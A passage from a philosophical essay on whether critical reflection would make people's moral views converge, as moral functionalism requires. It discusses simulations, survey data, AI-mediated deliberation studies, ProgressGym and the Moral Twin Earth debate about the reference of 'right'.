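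Two computer models give some idea of how much agreement reflection might produce. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe each case by five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how many features a case can differ in and still be covered. There are 128 such principles, excluding those that cover every case or none. Each simulated agent starts with a principle and considers the cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case, or change the tolerance.

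Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but the agents tended to reach different ones because they resolved conflicts in different ways. Agents given the same intuitions, the same initial principle or similar strategies diverged less, though even with extensive help of this sort they could still reach different equilibria.

The model may exaggerate the problem because its agents, unlike people who reflect well, can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. All their later principles have to fit that decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, but it probably also makes it harder for agents to agree.

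*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) models agents that alternate between improving their commitments and improving their theory, and can revise any commitment. Each agent gives a weight of 0.55 to how well the theory accounts for the commitments, 0.35 to how much the theory explains with few principles, and 0.10 to how close the commitments stay to the original ones. In one example, an agent starts with three verdicts: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and nobody may shove a man off a bridge to stop it. The principle that one must not kill someone to save five people implies the first and third verdicts but contradicts the second. With these weights, the agent adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

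Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated problems, each with seven claims and a set of arguments connecting them. Each problem was given to two agents with different random commitments. About half of the runs ended in a full equilibrium, in which the agent's theory accounts for all of its commitments and implies nothing else.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Starting points with only one possible full equilibrium, among those that reached any | 77% |
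| Pairs of agents who reached the same equilibrium, when each had only one | 27% |
| Pairs whose commitments were compatible at the start | 7% |
| Pairs whose commitments were compatible at the end | 31% |

Two agents' commitments are compatible if one person could hold them all without contradiction, which is a much weaker condition than having the same commitments. Reflection brought the agents closer together on this measure, but most pairs still contradicted each other at the end. In nearly a quarter of the cases that reached an equilibrium, the same starting point could lead to more than one equilibrium, because the agent sometimes had to choose at random between equally good revisions.

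We can't infer from these percentages how often people would agree, because real people begin with far more in common than randomly generated agents do. More usefully, agents ended up with compatible commitments more often when Freivogel gave more weight to having a simple, wide-ranging theory. This seems likely to hold for people too, since there are fewer simple theories to choose from. But one dispute about critical reflection is how much simplicity should count. Utilitarians often regard simplicity as a strong point in their theory's favor, while particularists think that the search for simple principles distorts morality. Choosing the weight that produces the most agreement wouldn't settle the dispute, because a consensus arranged this way might well be bogus.

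In both models the agents reflect alone, whereas Jackson's definition involves debate. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence one another. Talking to others can give people arguments they would never have thought of, but it can also make them conform, and we would again need a standard to distinguish learning from conformity.

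### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disagreements depend on mistakes about facts, or on bias or self-interest. The dispute over whether a widow may eat fish is one of them, if Turiel and colleagues are right. This is a good reason to think that if people reflected with better information, it would bring their moral views closer together.

It is much less clear that reflection would remove all disagreement. Ann and Ben could agree about every medical fact, have no personal stake, and agree that life, autonomy and suffering all matter, yet still disagree about euthanasia. Robinson observes that people who agree on the relevant considerations typically have no neutral way to measure how much each one counts. What counts as bias can also be a moral question. A strict utilitarian would call someone biased for caring more about their own children than about strangers, but most people would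 call that good parenting.

Jackson and Pettit defend optimism by pointing out that moral philosophers write books and give talks about what is right, and surely many of them do so because they think they have some chance of convincing people. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds the idea of moral agreement absurd. But a philosopher can have a reason to write a book just by hoping to change some readers' minds about some questions, without believing that everyone would eventually agree about everything. And if many philosophers do believe that everyone would, they have been writing such books for a long time without agreeing on a theory, which is at least some evidence against that belief.

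Jackson's claim that ordinary people expect convergence is open to a similar doubt. People argue about politics and film without supposing that the argument would end in universal agreement if it went on long enough. In the experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues, people were also less sure that only one side could be correct when the two sides came from very different cultures. Perhaps people expect agreement among those who already have much in common, and have no settled view about everyone else.

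The best reply may be to concede that reflection could have more than one acceptable endpoint, but say that "right" has a definite meaning wherever all those endpoints agree. Like most useful words, "bald" has borderline cases, but some people are definitely bald. Jackson and Pettit allow for something like this when they say that several mature moralities could be similar enough for real agreement and disagreement on many issues. This also makes the 32 communities less alarming, because two people who differ on only one of the five open questions give the same answer to every other moral question, even though Jackson's strict definition puts them in different communities.

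How large the shared core would be depends on who is reflecting. Freivogel also ran the model from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments on each of 30 problems. In a typical problem, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. This shows that reflection doesn't simply give people back whatever they started with. But in all 30 problems, each of the seven claims was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so there was no shared core.

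That result depends on including starting points that no human being would have. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests trying many starting points and methods of reflection, and ruling out the moral views that aren't stable. It expects that among arbitrary minds, those that wanted to increase suffering might be about as common as those that wanted to reduce it. Among minds that had evolved in societies, most would want to reduce it. Hardly any honest process of human reflection would end in approval of killing someone for their wallet. So there is probably a core of moral views that people would share after reflection, and it probably includes most of what they need to get through an ordinary day without wronging anyone.

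But a determinate target has to settle the cases that matter, including ones that people find hard. The core would not settle the question of euthanasia if some acceptable routes led to Ann's view and others to Ben's. A stricter account of good reflection would exclude some routes and make the core larger, but Ann and Ben would each have reason to resist an account that excluded the routes to their own view.

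## What does the evidence show about how moral opinion changes?

Whether reflection would bring Ann and Ben to the same view of euthanasia is partly a question of fact. Nobody has observed a whole community finish reflecting on such a question. But researchers have measured how moral opinion changes over forty years of surveys, during an hour's discussion, and during a philosophy degree. Others have trained AI systems to predict moral change, or asked people which changes they would count as improvements.

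On Jackson's definition, a change is part of folk morality's maturing only if debate and critical reflection produced it. A change in average opinion doesn't show that they did. Suppose 30 percent of the older half of a population accept euthanasia and 70 percent of the younger half do, so 50 percent accept it overall. Once the older half have died and been replaced by people with the same views as the younger half, 70 percent will accept it, although nobody has changed their mind. Perhaps the younger people had better reasons, but the percentages would be the same if they didn't.

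### Four decades of surveys

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about subjects such as divorce, religion and bringing up children. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. (This is Joshua Conrad Jackson of the University of Chicago, not the philosopher Frank Jackson.) They took the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. They then measured how much these averages varied between countries in each round.

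The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and for the importance of obedience in children. Between the first round and the last, it increased by 141 percent for homosexuality and 61 percent for euthanasia. But neighbouring countries became more alike. The growing spread suggests that more contact between societies is not enough to produce moral agreement.

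The gap between two countries can grow even when they are heading for the same place. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30 although both ratings rose. Similarly, if approval of divorce rose steadily from 20 to 80 percent over thirty years in two countries, but started rising twenty years later in the second, the gap would grow to 40 points in the first twenty years and disappear by year fifty. A survey that covered only the first twenty years would show divergence.

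Some evidence supports this more hopeful reading. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, Christian Welzel found that "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose in almost every country studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Jackson and Medvedev also found that divergence has slowed. But on the seven questions that diverged most, average opinion in Africa and Asia has hardly moved, and some countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

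Even if moral opinion were changing in the same direction in every country, it might not be maturing. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth may have led Western countries toward emancipative values while having less effect elsewhere, though they say the cause is uncertain. To read the Western trend as maturing, we would have to assume that wealth helped people reflect better, perhaps by giving them more education and fewer reasons to be afraid. Someone with traditional values could reply that wealth only made old obligations easier to neglect. The survey can't settle this because it doesn't record the reasons for people's answers.

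### Agreeing on a statement and sharing a view

Experiments on group discussion come closer to what Jackson had in mind, because participants consider each other's reasons and researchers can compare them with people who don't. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. They considered policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The researchers named their AI system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

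Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons, and never spoke to the other members. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The members ranked the most promising statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions. In a separate test, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

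People can endorse a statement without sharing a view. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't. All five might endorse the statement "Most of us favour votes at 16, but we take seriously the worry that 16-year-olds lack experience" and still vote as they would have before. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have endorsed a statement as a form of "settled disagreement", because it came from a fair process.

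They therefore also asked people for their own positions before and after the discussions. They measured agreement in a group as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, did not move closer together.

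Participants' descriptions of their own views are harder to interpret. After 60 percent of discussions, they said their view had not changed, and after 30 percent, that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet 67 percent of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view. So at least 27 percent of the time, they chose the group's statement but reported no change of view. The statement may have put what they already thought into better words, or they may have changed their mind without noticing. A researcher looking for platitudes would need to know which, and also to check that people on opposite sides hadn't interpreted the same careful wording differently.

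Two hundred people, chosen to represent the UK population, then joined an online citizens' assembly in which every group discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that opinion on five of these questions moved in the same direction across groups. Opinion on Brexit did not move, but the share who thought the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent.

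This is better evidence of maturing than anything in the World Values Survey. The groups had different members, who wrote different things, so the movement probably wasn't due to who happened to be in each group. Tessler and colleagues also found no sign that the movement was explained by a slant in the machine's statements. But the assembly had no stage for checking facts or hearing from experts, and participants gave their final positions straight after the discussions. To count the changes as maturing, we would have to assume that people would keep their new views after learning more.

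There is also some reason to worry about conformity. In the main experiments, the side that began with more members grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the smaller side grew in 20 to 26 percent. If groups tend to move toward their initial majority, two groups could hear equally good arguments and become unanimous on opposite sides. Repeating the discussion with the same people in different groups would help show how much the outcome depends on the initial majority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* observes that researchers have so far done relatively little to test how well AI tools of this kind work.

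### What years of philosophy change

Professional philosophers spend much longer than an hour considering moral arguments. In late 2020, 1,785 of them, about a quarter of those invited, completed a long questionnaire about their views. The table gives the percentage who accepted each answer or leaned toward it.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months, in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
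| Should one divert a trolley from five people toward one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18% |
| Which moral theory is best? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

The remaining philosophers gave other answers, and some chose more than one moral theory. (Virtue ethics starts from good character rather than duties or results.) Philosophers agree much more about abortion than about which moral theory is best. We would expect this if reflection led to a shared core of verdicts without settling what explains them, but also if philosophy attracted people who already had similar politics.

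The effects of training are hard to separate from the effects of who chooses to be trained. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including vegetarianism, charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists had somewhat stricter views on some of these matters. Studying ethics may have made them stricter, or strict people may be more likely to take up ethics.

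A better method is to follow the same people as they learn. Researchers did this with 226 philosophy and cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Warsaw. They asked the students about the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over three and a half years, and scored each answer from −5 to 5 based on the student's verdict and confidence.

The largest changes came in the first semester and concerned two puzzles about knowledge that the philosophy students' epistemology course covered in detail. Compared with the cognitive science students, the philosophy students moved about two points toward the standard philosophical answer on each. They showed no similar movement on a third puzzle about knowledge, which the course didn't cover. If the standard answer to that puzzle was right, students who had become better at thinking about knowledge in general should have moved toward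 it too. The researchers suspect that many students simply adopted the answers they had learned in class.

Responses to the moral cases showed even less steady progress. In one case, by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone wakes up connected to a famous violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Thomson argued that it is permissible to disconnect. Halfway through a year-long ethics course, the philosophy students had moved about one point toward thinking there is a duty to stay connected, but by the end they had moved back. Researchers who tested them only at the halfway point might have mistaken a temporary shift for the result of moral education.

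*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* draws on records of more than half a million American undergraduates and reports evidence that studying philosophy improves intellectual abilities and dispositions. The measures included tests of verbal and logical reasoning. But people can become better at reasoning without moving toward the same moral verdicts, because two people who reason well may start from different convictions.

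We can count a student's new verdict as more mature only if we assume that they accepted it because of the arguments rather than the teacher or the reading list. Researchers could test this by teaching the same argument through different examples and checking whether students apply it to cases they have never discussed. If the argument persuaded them, its effect should carry over to those cases. In Warsaw it mostly didn't, though a few undergraduate courses fall far short of the reflection Jackson describes.

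### Treating later values as better

A machine could learn from much longer periods than any of these studies cover. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to learn from historical texts how moral progress happens. They worry that systems trained on present opinion will reinforce today's moral mistakes, as a system trained in an earlier century might have reinforced support for slavery.

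"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses texts written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. For each of nine centuries, it trains two language models on that century's texts to stand in for the people of the time. It then summarizes each model's values as 19 numbers, based on the model's answers to about 5,100 questions. In one test, PG-Predict, an AI system learns from the preferences of each century's model in turn and scores well if its own values are close to those of later centuries' models.

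The scoring rule gives extra credit for similarity to later values. For each century, it takes the system's greatest similarity to the values of that century or any later one. The score is the sum of these similarities. The table applies this rule to two imaginary systems over three centuries.

| | Similarity to first century | Similarity to second | Similarity to third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
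| System A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| System B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 |

The two systems have the same three similarities in reverse order, but B scores much higher because it is closest to the last century. Using this score as a measure of progress, as Qiu and colleagues do, assumes that progress goes in whatever direction history went. If people became crueller from one century to the next, a system that predicted this would score higher for it. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as strictly neutral about values, on the grounds that it makes no assumption about which direction moral progress takes.

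The test therefore measures change, and we need a further assumption to call that change maturing. We might assume that people keep what survives criticism, so that later values are usually better supported than earlier ones. This is plausible for the abolition of slavery, which people argued about at length. It is much less plausible for changes that followed conquest, censorship or a new fashion. A model trained only to continue past trends would not distinguish these changes from the results of argument, so it could easily predict the bogus kind of maturity that worries Robinson.

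Prediction is also difficult in practice. Qiu and colleagues compared systems that extend past trends into the future with simpler ones that learn each century's preferences in turn. A system that made no forecasts had the best score on PG-Predict, 31.7, while the best forecasting system scored 31.3. They describe these results as exploratory. The historical models all started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Almost all the documents are in English, and those from earlier centuries can represent only the small part of the population that could write.

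An AI that predicts moral change might also cause it. In another test, Qiu and colleagues imitated people taking advice from machines by letting the AI's answers influence the model that stands in for people. If people adopted a view because a popular AI had predicted they would, the prediction would be correct but would give us no reason to think the view was more mature.

### Asking people which changes are improvements

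Researchers can ask people to compare earlier and later values instead of assuming that the later ones are better. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering a difficult question. In one of the three questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

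GPT-4 interviewed the participants and helped each one describe a value as a list of things to attend to. If someone began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves. It then wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might make clear what was important about the other, or balance it against other things that matter.

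When most participants agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, contains 85 values and 100 arrows. For example, participants thought it wiser to help people express their own understanding than to give them a list of different viewpoints. The arrows almost never formed a circle, and 89 percent of participants thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph.

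A graph like this comes closer to recording how morality matures than a list of opinions does, because the participants themselves say which changes are improvements. It also lets someone with an unusual but valuable perspective influence the result. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for web pages, which favours values that people reach from other highly ranked values. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, but did not do so in a simple count of votes.

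However, the participants judged changes in fictional people, not in themselves. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show other participants an equally well-written story in which someone makes the opposite change. If they approved of that change too, the arrow would depend more on the writing than on the values.

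The agreement is also narrow. Participants with opposite views of abortion could agree that a chatbot should help the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to, but that is agreement about how to give advice, and it leaves open whether abortion is wrong. The interviews moved people from slogans to what they pay attention to, and may have uncovered values they really share. But "abortion is wrong" is also a moral judgment, and a theory of what "wrong" means has to account for it even though it is divisive.

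Another approach is to ask people whether they would accept the result of good reflection even if they disliked it. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe put this question to a non-representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a given moral question in the next ten years. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said strong evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their view.

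The participants were more flexible about procedures. They rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked them to imagine a future society whose members were far more intelligent and better educated than people today and considered every perspective. When told to assume that a procedure had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, participants on average still approved of every procedure except relying on friends and family.

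This bears on Robinson's doubt about how firmly people are committed to standards of reflection. It gives Jackson only limited support. The participants were judging how to make policy, and someone can accept that a fair vote should decide the law while still believing the majority is wrong. They also approved of several procedures, which might give different answers. Most expected the procedures to favour their own views, although Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that this expectation explained only part of their approval. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes.

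Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) report in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, the workshop version of the study, that support weakened when they described the decision-makers as having moral or political beliefs opposite to the participant's own. Many people in any real debate about abortion will fit that description.

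## Do people with different moral theories mean the same thing by "right"?

Moral functionalism implies that if reflection would lead two people to different moral theories, some of their disagreements may be merely verbal. Yet people who disagree about abortion don't think that defining their words would settle the argument. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through a thought experiment about two planets.

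### Moral Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". If someone from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and someone from Twin Earth says "Water is not H₂O", they are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

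Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted this story to ethics in the early 1990s. On Moral Twin Earth, people use words like "good" and "obligatory" much as people on Earth do. They use them to discuss one another's well-being, tend to act on their moral judgments, and usually let those judgments override other considerations. But they apply the words by a different moral theory. We can suppose that their judgments depend on duties, while those on Earth depend on the results of acts.

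Horgan and Timmons first used the story against the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever properties causally regulate its use. They later turned it against Jackson in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009).

Elliott and Isserow retell the Moral Twin Earth case with two characters. Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is obligatory. Kano, from Moral Twin Earth, says that it isn't. Each is applying their own planet's theory correctly. According to moral functionalism, Sonya's word refers to the property that fills the "obligatory" role in Earth's folk morality, and Kano's word refers to the property that fills the corresponding role in his. If giving to charity has Sonya's property and lacks Kano's, both statements are true. Horgan and Timmons conclude that, on Jackson's view, the two are merely "talking past one another".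 Yet many people, including Elliott and Isserow, feel that Sonya and Kano probably disagree about something important.

The feeling depends on how alike the planets are. If people on the other planet called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, and said that doing what is "obligatory" promotes fat loss, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

Jackson could reply that both planets would reach the same mature folk morality. But as the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) points out, idealizing the two communities' views might not lead them to the same theory.

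Horgan and Timmons also charge that moral functionalism is "objectionably human-centered". If human folk morality is built into the concept of obligation, beings with a different folk morality can't have that concept, only a counterpart of it, and neither side could understand the other.

Elliott and Isserow have a good answer to this. According to moral functionalism, Sonya understands her own theory if she knows how the properties it describes relate to one another and to the non-moral world. Someone who knows that can imagine those relations rearranged, and so can understand other theories too. Otherwise nobody could consider changing their own community's morality. Sonya could also state Kano's theory in English, because its Ramsey sentence contains no moral words. So people on the two planets can understand each other, but it doesn't follow that Sonya should translate Kano's word as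 "obligatory".

### Accepting that they don't disagree

Some philosophers accept that Sonya and Kano don't disagree, and then have to explain why they seem to. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, describes two explanations. One is that readers overlook details of the case, and may forget, for instance, that the two words refer to different properties. The other is that the impression of disagreement reflects the limits of what readers know. When real foreigners use a word much as we use "obligatory", we can't see which property it refers to, and it is usually sensible to assume that it is the same one as ours. Rubin argues that neither explanation succeeds, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the impression against a similar attack by Jorn Sonderholm.

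If people felt there was a disagreement only because they overlooked details, the feeling should fade once someone spelled the details out. This happens with water, where nobody sees a dispute after hearing about XYZ. But suppose Sonya and Kano move to the same colony and have to vote on whether to tax everyone for charity. Learning that their words refer to different properties would give neither a reason to change their vote or to stop trying to change the other's. They would still disagree about something, even if it isn't the truth of a single sentence.

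### Disagreement without shared meaning

Elliott and Isserow accept that Sonya and Kano may mean different things, but deny that this makes their dispute merely verbal. They distinguish a disagreement, which is a conflict between two people's beliefs, from a dispute, which is an attempt to put a disagreement into words. People can still disagree even if they express their disagreement badly.

Suppose Kano says that it is fine to torture puppies for fun, and Sonya is horrified until she learns that on Kano's planet "torture" means "play with". Their dispute was merely verbal. Now suppose Kano uses "torture" as Sonya does and says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and she learns that by "conscious" he means "able to speak". She had misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because she thinks it is wrong to torture conscious beings whether or not they can speak.

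Elliott and Isserow think the argument about charity resembles the second case. Sonya believes that obligations give people especially weighty reasons that don't depend on self-interest, so she believes people have such reasons to give to charity. Kano believes the same about what his planet calls obligations. Since giving to charity isn't one of them, he believes people have no such reasons to give. These beliefs conflict, although neither person needs the other's concept of obligation to hold them.

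This is a convincing account of the original story, but it assumes that people on both planets mean the same thing by "weighty reasons". Elliott and Isserow consider a version in which each planet's own theory also determines the meanings of all its words about reasons. They reply that if the two theories connect with the rest of the world in similar ways but classify acts differently, the theories will probably still conflict about the rest of the world.

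That is less convincing. One clause, for example, is that people who judge an act obligatory tend to do it. This clause is about Sonya's people and their concept when read on Earth, and about Kano's people and theirs when read on Moral Twin Earth, so both readings can be true. If all the links between moral judgment and the rest of life are like this, Sonya and Kano might have conflicting aims but no conflicting beliefs.

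Some other philosophers think the conflict lies in Sonya and Kano's opposed attitudes to giving, such as approval and indifference. Others think the two are really arguing about how people should use the word "obligatory". Elliott and Isserow regard these accounts as compatible with their own. Any of these accounts might explain the argument between Sonya and Kano, but none identifies a single property that people on both planets call "obligatory".

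### A role that both theories could fill

The two words might still refer to the same property, because moral functionalism requires only that a property come near enough to filling the role, and one property can come nearest to filling two slightly different roles. In the toy folk morality described earlier, the rules set scored higher than the happiness set whether the clause "the act with the best outcome is always right" had a weight of 3 or 6. If a word refers to whichever candidate scores highest, two communities that differed only in this way would mean the same thing by "wrong". But if one of them gave the clause a weight of 8, the happiness set would score higher there, by 18 to 17. Elliott and Isserow note that Horgan and Timmons therefore need theories that are different enough to pick out different properties but similar enough for the dispute to seem real. It isn't obvious that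 two theories can meet both conditions, though nothing rules it out.

Most other replies began as defences of Boyd's causal theory, and they may not all help Jackson. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, for example, leaves open whether its reply would work for moral functionalism. But Jackson could easily adopt one strategy, which is to look for a more general role that both communities' moral properties fill. Boyd thought that acts and policies are good to the extent that they satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation. Perhaps the two planets' moralities satisfy these needs in different ways. If so, "good" could refer on both planets to whatever satisfies them, and Sonya and Kano would be talking about the same thing.

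Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, compares this to diet. People in the Americas once met their nutritional needs with potatoes, corn and game, while people in Southeast Asia met theirs with rice, fish and greens. But the comparison also shows what is wrong with the strategy. Sonya or Kano could discover a mistake if one planet's morality satisfied people's needs better than the other's, but not if both satisfied them perfectly. For example, the need for friendship might be fully met both by friendships in which people keep their promises even when it hurts and by friendships in which they forgive a broken promise that spared someone distress.

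A defender of the strategy can say that only some moral codes could fill the role. Many imaginable codes would fail to satisfy anyone's needs, just as minds can't be made of blue cheese because cheese can't do what brains do. Stamatiadis-Bréhier agrees that there are limits but sees no reason to assume they leave only one code. If the defender accepts several, then conflicting moral theories are all true, which is hard to distinguish from relativism. To rule out all but one, the defender would need controversial claims about human nature or ethics itself.

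Jackson and Pettit find a general role by asking what moral language is for. They compare morality with money. The economist Carl Menger explained in 1892 how money could have arisen because it helps people exchange goods. From an account like this, we can work out what counts as money without using the word "money" in the definition.

Jackson and Pettit think that a similar history would produce a definition of "right". People who live together, unlike hermits, need ways to settle competing claims and to cooperate. Moral words can help only if there are properties that it is good for a community to promote, people can reason about those properties, and believing that an act has one of them has some influence on what people do. Jackson and Pettit match these conditions to the input, internal role and output clauses of folk morality.

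This approach makes moral functionalism less dependent on people's current opinions. It also makes the theory less human-centered, since any creatures that live in groups would have a use for moral words. But the comparison with money suggests that the purpose of moral language won't settle what Sonya ought to do. Dollars and yen are both money because they serve the same purpose, but knowing that purpose doesn't tell a tourist which to take to a shop in Osaka. Similarly, the codes of Earth and Moral Twin Earth could both help people cooperate, and so both count as moralities. People accept that there are many currencies, but Sonya and Kano both assume that giving to charity can't be both obligatory and optional for the same person.

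The purpose may also be too easy to fulfil. A caste system can settle competing claims for centuries, but most people, on reflection, would not say that this makes it right. Jackson and Pettit could require that everyone find the settlement acceptable, but communities with different moral theories are likely to disagree about what counts as acceptable.

### Reference magnets

If several properties fill the role about equally well, "right" may refer to the most natural of them, as Lewis's idea of reference magnets suggests. On this idea, what a word refers to depends partly on how well a candidate fits people's use of the word, and partly on how natural the candidate is, meaning how far it marks a real division in the world rather than an arbitrary one. Before modern chemistry, people sometimes called pyrite "gold". We think they were mistaken, not that their word meant "gold or pyrite", because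 gold is a far more natural category and so a stronger magnet.

Mark van Roojen applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed it in 2016. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, people on both planets could be referring to it, even if it doesn't perfectly fit how either group talks. The table illustrates this with invented scores.

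| | Happiness property | Rules property |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with use on Earth | 95 | 90 |
| Fit with use on Moral Twin Earth | 90 | 95 |
| Naturalness | 30 | 20 |
| Total for Earth | 125 | 110 |
| Total for Moral Twin Earth | 120 | 115 |

The happiness property has the higher total on both planets, so both words refer to it. Kano therefore disagrees with Sonya and is wrong about some acts, even though he applies his planet's theory perfectly. But a magnet can overcome only a limited difference in use. If the happiness property's fit with use on Moral Twin Earth were 80, its total there would be 110, and Kano's word would refer to the rules property.

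A moral functionalist could use this idea to break ties between candidates, but it is hard to say which moral property is more natural. One measure is how briefly we can define a property in terms of the most basic ones. But definitions of happiness and promising in terms of particles would both be extremely long. We could instead judge naturalness relative to a subject, as "mammal" is a natural category in biology but not in physics. Stamatiadis-Bréhier objects that if naturalness in ethics depends on how well a property fills the moral role, two properties that fill it perfectly will still tie.

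*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stability of "wrong" differently. Roughly, the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes them most reasonable, where being reasonable includes responding to good reasons. Suppose people on both planets blame each other for acts they judge to be wrong, and there is good reason to blame people for the same acts on both planets. Then the correct interpretation gives their words the same reference. This would solve the problem of the two planets, but to apply it we have to assume something about which acts really deserve blame, which is close to what Sonya and Kano are arguing about.

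Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, questions how much any theory of reference could achieve. For a community to refer to a property, the property may only need to be natural enough, not the most natural. Suppose also that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows exactly which acts are right and which acts the locals call "right". The visitor still has to decide which of these facts to use in deciding what to do, and a theory of what the words mean won't settle that.

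### Why "water" has an anchor and "right" may not

Robinson explains why some words keep their reference when people's ideas about them differ, and why moral words may not. Someone who thinks nothing can burn underwater is mistaken, since magnesium can. The mistake doesn't change what this person means by "water", because all English speakers are talking about the same natural substance. Robinson calls this anchoring.

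Human conventions can also fix what a word means. Someone who has watched Australian football since childhood may be certain that players aren't allowed to pass the ball by punching it. They are wrong, because the game's written rules allow it. But when two people argue about whether a divan is a sofa, no substance or rulebook settles the matter, and each can be right in their own sense of the word.

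"Marriage" lies somewhere in between. Robinson mentions a wedding in northern China at which two brothers married one woman. English speakers can call this a marriage although it differs from the institution they know. They agree about typical cases, but their arguments about unusual ones often become arguments about what the word means.

Robinson suspects that "right" is like this. We can't point to a sample of rightness and say that this is what we are talking about. We also can't rely on people's intention to use moral words as others do, since Jackson and Pettit themselves point out that this intention doesn't guarantee success. Besides, someone who speaks only English can't intend to mean by "morally good" what Croatians mean by "moralno dobro".

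Without an anchor, each person's own concept helps determine what their word refers to. Ann, who thinks euthanasia is always wrong, and Ben, who thinks it is often right, may then refer to different properties by "right". Unlike Ann and Ben, though, the two people arguing about the sofa will probably drop the subject once they notice that they use the word differently.

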